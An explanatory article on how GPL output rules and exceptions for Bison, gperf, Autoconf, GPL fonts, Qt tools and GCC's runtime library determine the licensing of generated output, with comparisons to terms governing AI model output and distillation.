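# What copyleft exceptions for compiler and parser output mean for the licensing of AI output

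## When a program's license covers its output

Copyleft is a condition in a copyright license that requires anyone who distributes the work, or a version based on it, to use the same license. The best-known copyleft license is the GNU General Public License (GPL). The Free Software Foundation, an American nonprofit, published version 2 in 1991 and version 3 in 2007. The GPL covers the Linux kernel and many of the tools people use to write other programs.

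A compiler turns the text a programmer writes into instructions that a machine can run, and a parser generator writes the part of a program that reads structured text. If such a tool is under the GPL, its output usually is not. But some tools copy pieces of their own code into their output, and their developers had to write exceptions so that users could license the result as they chose. The answer for these tools depends on a few sentences of license text and on ordinary copyright law. Developers and lawyers now face a similar question about AI models, which produce text and code that other people publish, sell and use to build further models.

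### Copyright in software

The US copyright statute, published on govinfo as *Title 17—Copyrights*, protects original works of authorship once somebody has fixed them in a lasting form. It covers programs as literary works, but only to the extent that they contain the programmer's own expression. Copyright leaves the ideas and methods in a program free for anyone to use.

The owner of a copyright has the exclusive right to copy the work, distribute copies and prepare derivative works. Congress defined a derivative work as one based upon an earlier work, such as a translation or an abridgment. The House committee that reported the bill explained in 1976, in a note govinfo prints beneath the statute, that a new work infringes the right to prepare derivative works only if it incorporates a portion of the old one in some form. Music inspired by a novel would not normally infringe the novel's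 copyright.

It is uncertain how much a program must borrow from another before it counts as a derivative work. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends copyleft licenses, notes in its guide to copyleft that American appeals courts apply different tests. Copying a significant stretch of source code does not always make the new program derivative, because copyright may not protect that stretch. A program can also be derivative without repeating any lines of the earlier one, if it copies protected structure or organization. The GPL cannot change what counts as derivative under copyright law.

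### How the GPL imposes copyleft

Richard Stallman, who founded the GNU Project in 1984 to build a free operating system, devised copyleft to keep its programs free. Under copyleft, the author keeps the copyright but lets everyone copy, change and share the program, subject to a condition. Section 2(b) of version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL) contains this condition. As Valimaki (2005) quotes it, the section applies to any distributed work that "in whole or in part contains or is derived from the Program". Whoever distributes such a work must license all of it to everyone, at no charge, under the GPL.

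The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) serves the same purpose but uses new terms. Modifying a program means copying from it or adapting it in a way that requires copyright permission, and the result is a work "based on" the program. A "covered work" is the original program or a work based on it. To "convey" a work is, roughly, to let other people make or receive copies. Anyone who conveys a modified version must license the entire work under the GPL, but someone who keeps a modified version private does not have to.

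All of these definitions depend on copyright law. The GPL's conditions apply only to acts that need the copyright owner's permission. The GNU Project's *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* applies this reasoning to fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and says that a person who does not need the developers' permission can ignore any terms they set.

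### The output rule

Versions 2 and 3 of the GPL both contain a rule about output. Under section 0 of version 2, anyone may run the program without restriction, and the license covers the output only if its contents are themselves a work based on the program, "independent of having been made by running the ...". Section 2 of version 3 has a shorter rule, under which the license covers output "only if the output, given its content, constitutes a covered work".

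Whether a program's license covers an output file therefore depends on what the file contains, not on which tool made it. The answer would be the same if someone had typed out the same file by hand while looking at the tool's source code.

People can therefore write nonfree programs in Emacs, a GPL-covered text editor, and compile them with GCC, the GNU compiler. The GNU Project explains in its FAQ that the copyright on an editor or compiler does not cover the code its users write. It also considers a developer who has written a hardware design tool and wants every design made with it to be free. The Project answers that this is in general "legally impossible", because copyright gives a tool's author no say over what people make from their own data. The developer could make the tool copy some of its own text into each design, but if that text served no practical purpose, users could delete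 it and keep the rest without conditions.

Copied text is harder to remove from a program's output when it serves a purpose. Bison, a parser generator, copies a ready-made parser into its output, and the GPL would cover that part of every user's file if the GNU Project had not made an exception. A later wording of the FAQ, quoted in a message on the mailing list LibrePlanet (2020), adds a case that doesn't involve compilers. When a program fills the screen with its own text or art, the copyright on that text or art also covers the output.

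The contents of an output file can be sorted by where they came from. According to the GNU Project, material from the tool stays under the tool's license, and material from the user's input keeps the input's copyright status even after the tool translates it into another form. In its answers on output, the GNU Project says little about material that comes from neither. Suppose a GPL-covered drawing program inserts clip art that belongs to an outside company. By the logic of the output rule, the company's terms apply to the clip art. The GPL doesn't cover it because it isn't part of the program, and the user has no claim to it either.

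Traditional programming tools usually produce little text that comes from neither the program nor the user's input. Most of a language model's output falls into this third category, because the sentences of an answer seldom appear in the software that runs the model or in the user's request. This is an inference from the wording of the rule, which the Free Software Foundation wrote decades before such models existed, and it is the main reason to be careful about applying the rule to them.

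### A worked example: gperf

The GNU tool gperf is a convenient example because its manual explicitly addresses whether the tool's license, the GPL, also covers the code it writes. A programmer gives gperf a list of keywords, such as the reserved words of a programming language, and gperf writes a small piece of code that quickly checks whether a given word is on the list.

According to *The Copyright of the Output*, a section of the GNU Project's gperf manual, only about seven lines of gperf's output come directly from gperf's source code. The GNU Project considers that too little to be significant and concludes that the output is not a "work based on gperf" in the sense of the GNU General Public License version 3. But the output contains essentially all of the input file, which makes it a derivative work of the input. Under most software licenses, it therefore has the same license and copyright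 holder as the input.

A company that feeds gperf its own keyword file can keep the output proprietary. If the keyword file comes from somebody else's GPL-covered project, the GPL will govern the output because of the input's license, not gperf's. The output also contains numbers that gperf computes to make the lookup work, which appear in neither its source code nor the input file. The manual does not discuss these numbers separately, but under the GNU Project's general view that translated material follows the input, they would be licensed like the keywords.

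The GNU Project, not a court, judged seven lines too few to be significant. That should reassure users of gperf, since a tool's publishers would have a hard time suing over copying they have publicly called insignificant. It is weaker guidance for anyone else. Neither version of the GPL contains a line count, and courts differ so much in how they approach derivative works in software that seven lines of some other program might be worth suing over.

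### Adding permissions and removing restrictions

When the tool's share of the output is too large to dismiss in this way, the copyright holders can waive part of their rights. Section 7 of GPL version 3 lets them do this through "additional permissions", which it defines as terms that make exceptions from one or more of the license's conditions. An output exception is an additional permission that lets users license output as they choose, even though it contains part of the tool. GCC has such an exception, but it depends on how the user compiled the program.

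Some details of section 7 matter for how long such a permission lasts:

- A permission can apply to the whole program or to one part. If it applies to one part, people may use that part separately under the permission, but the program as a whole remains under the plain GPL.
- Anyone who passes on a copy may remove the permission from it. A developer who publishes a modified version of a tool can therefore drop the output exception, and users of that version would lose its benefit.
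- People may add permissions only to material that they contributed, and only if they hold the copyright or can speak for whoever does.

Authors attached exceptions to the GPL well before section 7 existed. The GNU Project supplied sample wording for use with version 2 and warned that only a program's copyright holders can authorize an exception. A developer who has built on other people's GPL-covered code therefore needs their approval first, which is much harder to get from hundreds of owners than from a single foundation.

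Section 7 allows only six kinds of limiting term on material that a person adds to a program: different warranty disclaimers, requirements to preserve notices and credits, requirements to label origin and changes honestly, limits on using authors' names for publicity, refusals to grant trademark rights, and indemnities for the authors when a distributor takes on liability. Any other limiting term is a "further restriction". If a program arrives with a notice that the GPL governs it together with such a term, the recipient may remove the term. Bans on commercial use and on using the program's output to build a competing product are both further restrictions.

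The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains that section 7 applies whether an extra term sits in a formal license document or in an informal exception, so relabeling the term does not avoid section 7. Version 2 already prohibited further restrictions, which is why the original BSD license, with its advertising clause, is incompatible with it. Version 3 added the recipient's right to remove the offending term.

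### License and contract

Everything so far concerns copyright licenses, which give permission with conditions. A contract is an exchange of promises that binds the people who agreed to it. The GPL's drafters relied on a copyright license rather than a contract. Under section 9 of version 3, anyone can receive or run a program without accepting the license. But only the license gives permission to modify or distribute the program, so someone who does either without accepting it infringes copyright. The copyright holder does not need to prove that the infringer agreed to anything.

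An American appeals court considered this reasoning for a different free license, the Artistic License, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in an opinion by Judge Hochberg (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that offered free software under that license for programming the chips in model locomotives. A commercial competitor allegedly copied some of the project's files into its own product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the description of changes that the license required. The trial court saw at most a breach of contract, but the appeals court disagreed. An owner can sue for infringement when someone ignores a license condition, because that person is acting outside the permission, but has only contract law to rely on if the term is a covenant, meaning a promise. The Artistic License granted its rights "provided that" users did certain things, and under California law those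 words typically mark a condition.

The distinction affected how easily an owner could get an early injunction, which requires showing irreparable harm. Courts in that region presumed such harm in infringement cases but not in contract cases. Hochberg noted that a more recent Supreme Court decision might undermine the presumption.

Copyright and contract also differ in whom they bind, and this difference matters more for the licensing of output. If a file contains protected code, the code's copyright owner can object to unauthorized copying by anyone who has the file. If the file contains none of the tool's code, the toolmaker has no copyright claim over it and can rely only on what the user promised. A contract could forbid the user to do certain things with the output, but someone else who found the file online would ordinarily not have agreed to it. A toolmaker who distributes other people's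 GPL-covered code has another difficulty, because section 10 of GPL version 3 forbids further restrictions on the rights the license grants, including the right to run the program.

In practice, one document can be both a license and a contract. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018, found GPL-covered software in it, and sued in 2021 for the source code. It sued as a buyer, claiming to be a third-party beneficiary, someone outside a contract whom the contract is meant to benefit. Copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases over GPL version 2, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2026). In December 2023 a California court held that federal copyright law did not displace the Conservancy's contract claim, but DLA Piper (2024) reported that the order left open whether a buyer has such rights. The Conservancy's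 theory would let more people enforce the GPL without extending the license to more works.

Companies that release AI models also use licenses and contracts, and four terms help explain them. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, usually using very large collections of text or other data, until the model performs well. The weights are the resulting numbers, which determine how the model behaves. Output is what the model produces when somebody uses it, such as an answer or code. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

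## Bison and other tools that copy their own text into the output

Compilers, databases and calculators need a parser to work out the structure of the text they receive. Instead of writing the parser by hand, programmers often describe that structure in a short file called a grammar, and a parser generator such as Bison turns the grammar into code. Bison copies some of its own code into every parser. Until the Free Software Foundation made an exception for that code, anyone who distributed a program containing a Bison parser had to make the whole program free software.

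### Inside a generated parser

This grammar is enough for a calculator that adds and multiplies:

```
expr:  expr '+' term   { $$ = $1 + $3; }
    |  term
    ;
term:  term '*' NUM    { $$ = $1 * $3; }
    |  NUM
    ;
```

An expression (`expr`) is either a single term or a shorter expression followed by a plus sign and a term. A term is a number or a product of numbers. The code in braces is an action, which the parser runs after recognizing the pattern to its left. In an action, `$1` and `$3` stand for the values of the first and third items in the pattern, and `$$` stands for the result. Given 2 + 3 * 4, the parser multiplies before it adds, because the grammar makes the product a single term.

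Bison turns these few lines into a C file more than a thousand lines long. Most of that file is the parser skeleton, prewritten code that reads one symbol after another, keeps track of unfinished expressions and reports syntax errors. Bison uses the same skeleton for a calculator as for a compiler. According to the GNU Project's *Conditions for Using Bison*, the skeleton is a verbatim copy of "a sizable piece of Bison". Richard Stallman wrote the skeleton for ordinary C parsers, and the Free Software Foundation holds the copyright.

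The skeleton needs tables, which are lists of numbers that Bison computes from the grammar. In the calculator, the tables make the parser keep reading if it has just seen a term and the next symbol is `*`. The usual view is that Bison's developers have no claim to the tables, but the reasons differ. The GNU Project's reasoning about translated input would give the tables the same copyright status as the grammar. Åberg (2019), in *Question about bison adding GPL copyright to the parser files*, considered everything outside the skeleton machine-generated and therefore not copyrightable. The disagreement could matter to a user who wants to stop others from copying the tables, but it doesn't affect what Bison's own license covers.

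Bison copies the user's actions into the skeleton with small substitutions. For example, `$1` becomes something like `yyvsp[-2]`, the place in memory where the parser has stored that value. Whoever wrote the actions keeps the copyright in them. The two sums in the calculator are too trivial for copyright to protect, but the actions in the grammar of a real programming language can run to thousands of lines.

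The licensing problem therefore comes from the skeleton alone. Heckenbach (2005) argued in *Query about GNU-GPL* that if Emacs had a command that inserted a long passage of its own GPL-covered text into the user's file, the file might have the same problem as a Bison parser. Editors seldom insert their own text this way, but a parser generator does so every time it produces a parser.

### From free software only to any license

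In 1988 Bison had its own license, a forerunner of the GPL. *Bison General Public License* (Stallman, 1988) required anyone who distributed a work containing Bison "or any part thereof" to license the whole work on the same terms. It had no rule for output and did not distinguish a modified copy of Bison from a parser generated by Bison. One paragraph gives instructions for writing to the Free Software Foundation about reusing parts of "GNU CC", the GNU compiler, so Stallman had apparently adapted the compiler's license without revising it for a tool that copies itself into its output.

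That fits the GNU Project's later explanation that the restriction on parsers came from applying its usual license to all of Bison's source code, including the skeleton, and not from "a special policy decision".

In the spring of 1988 a programmer named John Campbell asked on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, whether anything made with Bison had to be freely distributed. John Gilmore, who did not belong to the Foundation but had worked with it for some time, confirmed in *How the GNU copyright applies to output of language translators* (1988) that it did, because the output included a literal copy of a copyrighted parser. He added that the tables were not under copyright, so a user could remove the GNU parser, write a replacement and distribute the rest of Bison's output on any terms.

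Dave Sill had told Campbell the opposite because he read Bison's license file as covering only Bison and modified versions of it. After others corrected him, he accepted in *GNU licensing* (Sill, 1988) that the output contained copyrighted code but doubted that the Foundation could win in court. Bison's manual page did not mention the copyright, and finished parsers did not display a notice. The only warning was in a C file that the user might never have opened, so Sill thought it would be hard to prove that an offender had known.

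This argument was legally weak. Under American law, a copyright owner does not have to prove that an infringer knew about the copyright, although an innocent mistake can reduce the damages. But Sill was right that the terms were easy to miss, and the suggestion to put a notice in the license file and the manual page was sensible.

The Foundation dropped the restriction in Bison 1.24, which was out by October 1995. It added a notice to the skeleton that when Bison copies the skeleton into an output file, "you may use that output file without restriction". The GNU Project had concluded that the old terms were "doing little to encourage people to make other software free", though it denied any sympathy for people who make proprietary software. Elsewhere it adds that comparable tools already allowed use in nonfree programs.

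The two reasons are connected. Copyleft works when developers want the covered code badly enough to accept its terms. A company writing a proprietary program could easily use another parser generator, so the restriction drove people away from Bison without producing much free software.

The next release also made Gilmore's workaround practical. According to GNU Bison's *Bison News*, version 1.25 added a `--no-parser` option, which writes the tables without the skeleton and puts the user's actions in a separate file. A project can then supply its own parsing code and not need the exception.

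#### The exception in court

A federal court in Illinois applied the 1.24 exception in 2004. Computer Associates owned a database administration program whose source code included output from Bison. It accused Quest Software, which had hired several of the program's former developers, of using the code in a competing product. Judge Moran (2004), in *Computer Associates International v. Quest Software, Inc.*, held that the GPL did not restrict the Bison output because, although it contained some of Bison's source code, the Foundation had expressly allowed this commercial use. He also saw no evidence that any of the developers had used a version of Bison older than 1.24, which would have made the case harder.

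The decision is a narrow precedent. Phil Albert, a patent attorney writing for LinuxInsider, pointed out that the court had relied on the permission specific to Bison and had not interpreted the GPL. Albert also thought that Quest would have gained nothing if the exception had not applied. If Computer Associates had violated the GPL, Bison's copyright holder would have had a reason to sue it, but Quest would not have gained a license to the program.

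#### Extending the exception and narrowing it

The 1.24 exception covered only the standard C parser, which looks one symbol ahead to decide what to do. In 2002 Bison 1.50 added GLR parsers, which can handle ambiguous grammars, but their skeleton had no exception. A company that selected a GLR parser by adding the declaration `%glr-parser` to its grammar could be obliged to release its entire program under the GPL.

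This gap was deliberate, unlike the original restriction. Paul Hilfinger, who wrote the GLR skeleton, recalled in *Question about "Conditions for Using Bison" in Bison 2.0 documentation* (2005) that the lead maintainers had discussed the gap when they introduced it. Hilfinger now wanted the same terms for every skeleton because at some point "copylefting becomes shooting oneself in the foot". Demaille (2005) replied in the same thread that he had prompted Stallman to make the decision and did not object to changing it.

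The developers first planned to reuse the 1.24 wording, and a draft of the release notes stated that the Foundation would impose "no copyright restriction" on the output of the other skeletons either. After talks with Stallman, Eggert (2006) announced in *changes to special exception in Bison-generated parsers; 2.2 soon* that the exception would now cover all of Bison's skeletons. But the accompanying patch replaced the old sentence with a longer text that excludes certain parser generators.

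Version 2.2 clearly benefited people who used GLR or C++ parsers, but it replaced an unconditional permission with a conditional one for people who used ordinary C parsers. The release notes mentioned only the benefit, and Eggert's message gave no reason for the new condition. A likely reason is that the old wording let someone take a Bison output file, which contains the whole skeleton, and build a proprietary parser generator around it.

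The visibility problem Sill complained about remained after the change in 1.24. In 2005 a programmer wrote on a Bison mailing list that company lawyers could not review the terms, because these appeared only in generated files and the lawyers were not going to compile and run Bison. Jackson (2005), in *Bison COPYING confusion*, replied with the notice from a generated file, which begins with a standard GPL header followed by the exception. A developer of the database PostgreSQL misread a similar notice and thought the GPL might cover one of PostgreSQL's files. Tom Lane, another developer, replied that the text was Bison boilerplate, perhaps "not very well phrased", meant to exempt the file.

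### The current exception, clause by clause

The exception has had the same wording since Bison 2.2. It consists of a permission, a condition and an option. SPDX, a catalog of standard names for software licenses, reproduces the text as *Bison exception 2.2*.

The permission lets anyone include some or all of the skeleton in "a larger work" and distribute that work "under terms of your choice". Those terms can be proprietary, and the developer does not have to supply source code or mention the GPL. The permission covers only larger works, so anyone who extracts the skeleton and distributes it alone must still follow the GPL.

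The exception also no longer depends on how the skeleton got into the work. The 1.24 exception applied when Bison copied the skeleton into an output file. Under the current text, a programmer who pastes part of the skeleton into a program by hand seems to have the same permission as one who runs Bison. The exception now resembles the GPL's output rule in this respect.

The condition is that the larger work must not be "itself a parser generator using the skeleton", or a modified version of it, "as a parser skeleton". The last phrase means that the condition excludes only parser generators that copy the skeleton, modified or not, into the parsers they produce. Suppose a company writes a new parser generator and uses Bison to make the parser that reads its customers' grammars. The product contains Bison's skeleton but uses it only to read grammars, so it meets the condition if the code it copies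 into customers' parsers is the company's own.

Two users argued about the condition in 2019. Christian Schoenebeck imagined a tool, built with Bison, that converts programs from one programming language to another. If somebody used it to convert a parser, its output would be a parser, so Schoenebeck feared that the tool might count as a parser generator and lose the exception. Åberg replied that a parser generator produces a parser from a grammar, and that the condition was probably meant to keep the skeleton out of programs like Bison. Åberg's reading is better, because the converter does not use Bison's skeleton as the skeleton of anything it writes. But Åberg acknowledged that the text might need clarifying, and a careful company lawyer could reasonably want that.

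People who modify or redistribute Bison's parser skeleton may remove the exception, and then the plain GPL covers both the skeleton and the parsers made with it. A group could publish a variant of Bison whose parsers only free programs could include, as was the case before version 1.24. The Foundation wrote this option a year before GPL version 3 gave everyone a general right to remove additional permissions. A developer can also keep the exception in a GPL-covered rival based on Bison, leaving its users free to license their parsers as they like.

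Users have to look in the generated file to find out which terms apply. The GNU Project advises searching for "As a special exception" and reading what follows.

### Autoconf: a limit on people who change the tool

Autoconf, another GNU tool, writes the `configure` scripts that many programs use before installation to check what a computer offers. The scripts consist almost entirely of text from Autoconf. According to the GNU Project's *configure Scripts*, the GPL covered them in version 1 of Autoconf, but people may now use and distribute them without restriction. The GPL's coverage mattered less here than with Bison, because a configure script accompanies a program without becoming part of it, so even in version 1 the script did not put the program under the GPL.

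A permission that covered all output would have a loophole. Somebody could change Autoconf so that it printed its entire source code into every script. If the exception covered that script too, anyone with the script would have a copy of Autoconf free of the GPL.

The Foundation's first solution, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, a collection of license texts, divided Autoconf's source into "data" portions, which were designed for copying into scripts, and "non-data" portions, which were comments and the code that chooses which data to copy. Anyone whose changes could bring non-data text into the output had to delete the exception from the modified version.

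The 2009 text, which appears in SPDX's *Autoconf exception 3.0*, works the same way but defines its terms more formally. "Normally Copied Code" is everything that a given version of Autoconf can copy from its own code into its output, except debugging and tracing output. The rest of the program is "Ineligible Code". A programmer whose changes turn ineligible code into normally copied code voids the exception for the modified tool and must remove the exception before distributing that tool. The Foundation added that the exception does not imply that Autoconf's copyleft generally leaves third-party software unaffected.

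Bison's condition restricts what a user may build from the output, whereas Autoconf's applies only to people who modify the tool. Autoconf's 2009 text does not prohibit using configure scripts to build a competing tool.

### Fonts: a permission for documents

A font is also software, and a PDF file usually contains the fonts it needs, or at least the characters that appear in the text. A contributor to a Debian mailing list explained in *Copyleft font licensing* (2004) that, without an exception, the GPL would require anyone who distributed such a document to provide complete source code. That is impractical, and it defeats the purpose of embedding only a few characters to keep the file small.

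The contributor modeled the draft solution on an exception for GNAT, the GNU compiler for the Ada language. Another contributor pointed out that the GNU Project had already published a font exception. The Project's text, also in ScanCode LicenseDB, applies when someone creates a document and embeds the font "or unaltered portions of this font". The font then "does not by itself cause" the GPL to cover the document. The GPL may still cover the document for another reason, such as the inclusion of a chapter from a GPL-covered manual.

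The font exception is narrower than Bison's. A programmer can put Bison's skeleton under new terms as part of a larger work, but the font exception exempts only the document that embeds the font from the GPL. Under its wording, the font itself stays under the GPL, so a designer who extracted it from a PDF and turned it into a new font would have to follow the GPL. A new font is not a document, so the exception needs no clause about competing fonts.

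Paper documents do not need the font exception. In its *GNU FreeFont* FAQ, the GNU Project treats a printed page as output of the font, not as a copy of it. A PDF, however, contains the font software, and the Project explains that the exception is meant to allow the font's use in a non-GPL PDF.

### Qt: a limit on output that reappears in other output

Qt is a toolkit for building programs with graphical interfaces, which The Qt Company offers under commercial and free licenses. Several of its tools generate code, including uic, which turns the description of a window into C++ code that displays it. In December 2015, the company signed the *Software License Agreement* with the KDE Free Qt Foundation, which exists to keep Qt available to free software developers. The agreement contains the wording of an output exception for use with GPL version 3, and it lists uic and the parser generator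 qlalr among Qt's tools. According to the Qt Wiki, the tools usually come under either the commercial license or GPL version 3 with the exception.

The Qt Company's *Qt GPL exception 1.0* lets a developer create a larger work that contains a tool's output and distribute that work on any terms, subject to two conditions. The work must not be "otherwise derived from or based on" the tool, so the exception does not release a modified copy of uic from the GPL. The work must also "not in itself generate output that contains the output from this application", whether in original or modified form.

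That second condition resembles Bison's, but Bison's covers only parser generators, while Qt's covers any program that includes the Qt tool's output in its own, even if the program does not compete with Qt. For example, a medical device maker might write a tool that produces starter code for new control panels, including a standard window that the company once made with uic. The company's tool does not do uic's job, but it falls outside the exception because its output contains uic's output.

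A competitor can meet the condition. A company could write a replacement for uic, use uic to design the replacement's own windows, and sell the product under a proprietary license. The exception applies as long as the replacement generates its own code for customers and contains nothing else from uic.

The condition also matters only where The Qt Company holds a copyright. It refers to all of the tool's output, but some of that output merely translates the user's window design. A developer doesn't need the company's permission to reuse any part in which the company holds no copyright.

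A developer who doesn't qualify for Bison's exception has to accept the GPL or replace the skeleton. With Qt's exception, the developer may also have the option of buying a commercial license, so the condition may bring The Qt Company some sales. The Free Software Foundation earns nothing when a developer fails to meet Bison's condition.

### How close this comes to a ban on competing tools

Some AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' output. Bison's condition, which also names a competing product, is similar for a company that wants to copy Bison's skeleton into customers' parsers and keep its generator proprietary. For other competitors, the condition is much weaker than a ban.

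A developer who does not meet the condition loses the exception but can still build the tool under the GPL, which allows anyone to make and sell a competing parser generator that complies with its terms. A separate clause banning competing parser generators outright would be a further restriction, which recipients could remove under GPL version 3. The Foundation can attach the condition to the exception because the condition only limits an extra permission and leaves the rights in the GPL intact.

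The table compares Bison's exception with an imaginary contract in which a user promises not to use Bison's output to build a competing parser generator. It assumes that the competitor signed the contract and that the contract is enforceable.

| What the competitor does | Under Bison's exception and the GPL | Under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a proprietary generator that copies Bison's skeleton into customers' parsers | Infringes copyright | Breaks the promise |
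| Does the same but releases the generator under the GPL | Allowed | Breaks the promise |
| Builds a Bison-made parser into a proprietary generator to read grammars, but gives customers a skeleton of its own | Allowed | Breaks the promise |
| Studies thousands of Bison-made parsers, then writes a new skeleton that works the same way | Allowed, if it copies no protected expression | Breaks the promise |

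The last row shows the difference most clearly. Because copyright does not protect methods, a competitor may learn how Bison's parsers work and write new code that does the same job. The condition applies only to the skeleton's text, so it cannot prevent this, however many output files the competitor reads. The contract could, because it depends on what the competitor promised, whether or not they copied anything.

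Bison's condition has one advantage over the contract in that it also applies to a competitor who finds a Bison-made parser online and has never agreed to any terms.

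## GCC: permission that depends on how the program was compiled

GCC, the GNU Project's compiler, also puts some of its own code into what it produces. Users are less likely to notice this than with Bison, because a Bison parser is a readable file with a license notice at the top, while GCC's additions are machine code inside a finished program. The Free Software Foundation has long allowed that code in proprietary programs, but in 2009 it made the permission depend on which other software was used in the compilation.

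### Why compiled programs contain parts of GCC

Some small processors have no multiplication instruction. When GCC compiles `a * b` for such a processor, it can insert a call to a multiplication routine in libgcc, one of GCC's runtime libraries. A runtime library is code that comes with a compiler and becomes part of the programs it compiles, or that those programs need in order to run. Another of GCC's libraries, libstdc++, supplies common components of C++ programs, such as lists and text strings. Many of these are in header files, which the compiler reads together with the user's source code, so their code can end up in the compiled program.

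Bradley Kuhn worked on the 2009 exception at the Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC), a legal organization for free software projects. In his blog post *Welcome (Finally!) to the GCC Runtime Library Exception* (2009), he writes that a compiled program is a derivative work of both the user's source code and the runtime library. If the library were under the plain GPL, anyone who distributed a program compiled with GCC would have to put it under the GPL too. The GPL's output rule would not change this, because the program contains GPL-covered code.

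Kuhn says Stallman saw this problem while writing the first GCC and added an exception. The Free Software Foundation later gave its reasons in the *GCC Runtime Library Exception Rationale and FAQ*. The Foundation regards nonfree software as bad for society, but a ban on compiling such software with GCC "seemed likely to backfire". Using small libraries to limit the use of an entire compiler also seemed "like the tail wagging the dog".

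The 2009 exception still uses those small libraries as leverage, but its purpose is to discourage people from adding proprietary parts to GCC.

### The plugin problem

GCC first converts source code into an intermediate representation, the compiler's internal form of the program. It then optimizes this representation, rewriting it to make the program faster or smaller, and finally produces assembly code, a readable list of the processor's instructions.

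Adding a new optimization to GCC was difficult. Kuhn tried to learn how as a graduate student in the mid-1990s and gave up after a few days. A plugin system would have let researchers attach their own code without understanding all of GCC, but GCC's developers had resisted one because it might weaken the compiler's copyleft.

They feared that somebody would write a small plugin that saved the intermediate representation to a file. A proprietary program could then optimize that file, and a second plugin could load the result back into GCC. The two plugins would be under the GPL, but the optimizer, the valuable part, probably would not. Kuhn compared the optimizer to OpenOffice, which reads and writes Microsoft Word files without being a derivative work of Word. The Foundation wrote, a little more cautiously, that it might have been difficult to argue that the GPL covered such a program.

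The lawyer Eben Moglen, David Edelsohn of the committee that runs GCC, and a few others found a way around this. Programs compiled with GCC contain GCC code, so their distributors already needed the Foundation's permission. The Foundation could limit that permission to people who had kept proprietary software out of the compilation. On the project's mailing list, GCC developer Ian Lance Taylor (2008) called the idea "a nice little bit of legal jujitsu", although he agreed that the new license could damage the GCC community.

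The drafting took sixteen months, and Kuhn alone recorded 188 hours. Part of the work was routine. The Foundation had moved most of GCC to GPL version 3 after June 2007, but some libraries were still under version 2, and their files contained many exceptions that gave the same basic permissions in different words. The new text, an additional permission under section 7 of version 3, replaced those exceptions. Edelsohn announced it on 27 January 2009.

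### The terms of the exception

The current text is version 3.1 of the Free Software Foundation's *GCC Runtime Library Exception* (2009). It relies on five defined terms:

- The Runtime Library is a file whose copyright holder has marked it as being under GPL version 3 with this exception. Files in libgcc, libstdc++ and several other GCC libraries have this notice.
- An Independent Module is a file that needs the Runtime Library in order to run, or uses an interface the library provides, "but is not otherwise based on the Runtime Library". The user's own source files are the usual example.
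- Target Code is a compiler's output for a real or virtual processor, either ready to run or ready for a later tool such as an assembler or linker. Intermediate representation does not count.
- The Compilation Process turns code into Target Code. It starts from languages designed for people to write, or from Java bytecode, the form in which Java programs usually circulate.
- A Compilation Process is Eligible if it uses GCC alone, GCC with GPL-compatible software, or no work based on GCC at all.

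Software is GPL-compatible here if its license would allow someone to combine it with GCC. Many permissive licenses qualify, so the software does not have to be under the GPL.

Section 1 lets a developer distribute Target Code that combines the Runtime Library with Independent Modules, even where the GPL would otherwise forbid it, provided that "all Target Code was generated by Eligible Compilation Processes". The developer may choose the license, as long as it is consistent with the licenses of the Independent Modules. If a program includes a file from somebody else's GPL-covered project, the GPL still applies to the program because of that file.

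Because of the word "all", a developer who compiles even one file of a thousand-file program with GCC and a proprietary optimizer cannot use the permission for any part of the program.

Unlike the GPL's output rule, which depends only on what a file contains, the GCC exception depends on how the program was compiled. Two developers could therefore produce byte-for-byte identical programs, and only one of them might be free to keep the source code secret.

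### Four ways to compile a proprietary program

Suppose a company sells a proprietary photo editor written in C++, and generates some of the source code from templates. The program passes through these forms:

```
template -> C++ code -> intermediate representation -> assembly code -> object file -> program
            |---------------- Compilation Process -----------------|
```

If the company uses an ordinary copy of GCC, the process is Eligible and the permission holds. The company can sell the editor under its own license without releasing any source code. This is by far the most common case, and the Foundation said the 2009 changes should not affect anyone in it.

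The permission also holds if the company uses GCC with a proprietary assembler, which turns assembly code into an object file of machine code, or a proprietary linker, which joins object files into a program. Assembly code is already Target Code, so the Compilation Process has ended before either tool starts. The tool that fills in the templates can also be proprietary, because the process starts with the C++ code that tool writes.

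A company may instead compile the editor with a proprietary compiler that contains no part of GCC but link it with libstdc++, as developers for GNU/Linux often do. The process is Eligible because it involves no work based on GCC, and the permission holds whether the editor contains the library or loads it from a separate file. If the company also distributes libstdc++ separately, it must follow the GPL for the library and offer the library's source code, but this does not apply to the editor.

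The permission does not apply if the company compiles the editor using GCC with a proprietary optimizing plugin. The plugin works on the intermediate representation during the Compilation Process, so the process combines GCC with GPL-incompatible software. The editor still contains GCC's library code, so without the exception the company can distribute the editor only under the GPL.

According to the Foundation's FAQ, a developer can compile some files with GCC and others with a proprietary compiler, then link the results. The permission covers the whole program because each file has gone through an Eligible process. The condition is aimed at proprietary software that works on a file together with GCC.

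### Why intermediate representation is not Target Code

If the definition of Target Code did not exclude intermediate representation, a developer could argue that a saved file of it was compiler output ready for further processing, much like assembly code. The Compilation Process would then end when GCC wrote the file, and running a proprietary optimizer on that file would not affect the permission, just as using a proprietary assembler does not.

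Because of the exclusion, saving the intermediate representation to a file does not end the compilation process, which continues until the compiler produces assembly code or a later form. Any program that changes the file before then takes part in the process, even if it runs on another computer and shares no code with GCC.

So the Foundation can influence what people do with an optimizer that copyright law might not let it control directly. It can do this by owning code in what the optimizer helps to produce and attaching a condition to an extra permission for that code, as it does with Bison's skeleton. It does not need to show that the optimizer is a derivative work of GCC.

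The company from the example could therefore build and sell its optimizer. Customers could use it with GCC to compile GPL-covered programs, or to compile proprietary programs for their own use. But they could not distribute proprietary programs compiled this way, which would leave the company with few paying customers.

This leverage has limits. Whether a program compiled with GCC derives from GCC depends on the libraries, although Kuhn wrote that all such programs do. A developer could compile with a proprietary plugin and then replace GCC's libraries, much as Gilmore had suggested replacing Bison's parser. If no GCC code remained in the program, the developer would need no permission. Joe Buck (2009), a GCC developer commenting on *The new GCC runtime library exemption*, admitted that "sufficiently determined developers" could find ways around the text. He thought it would encourage free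 plugins and make the Foundation more comfortable with allowing plugins at all.

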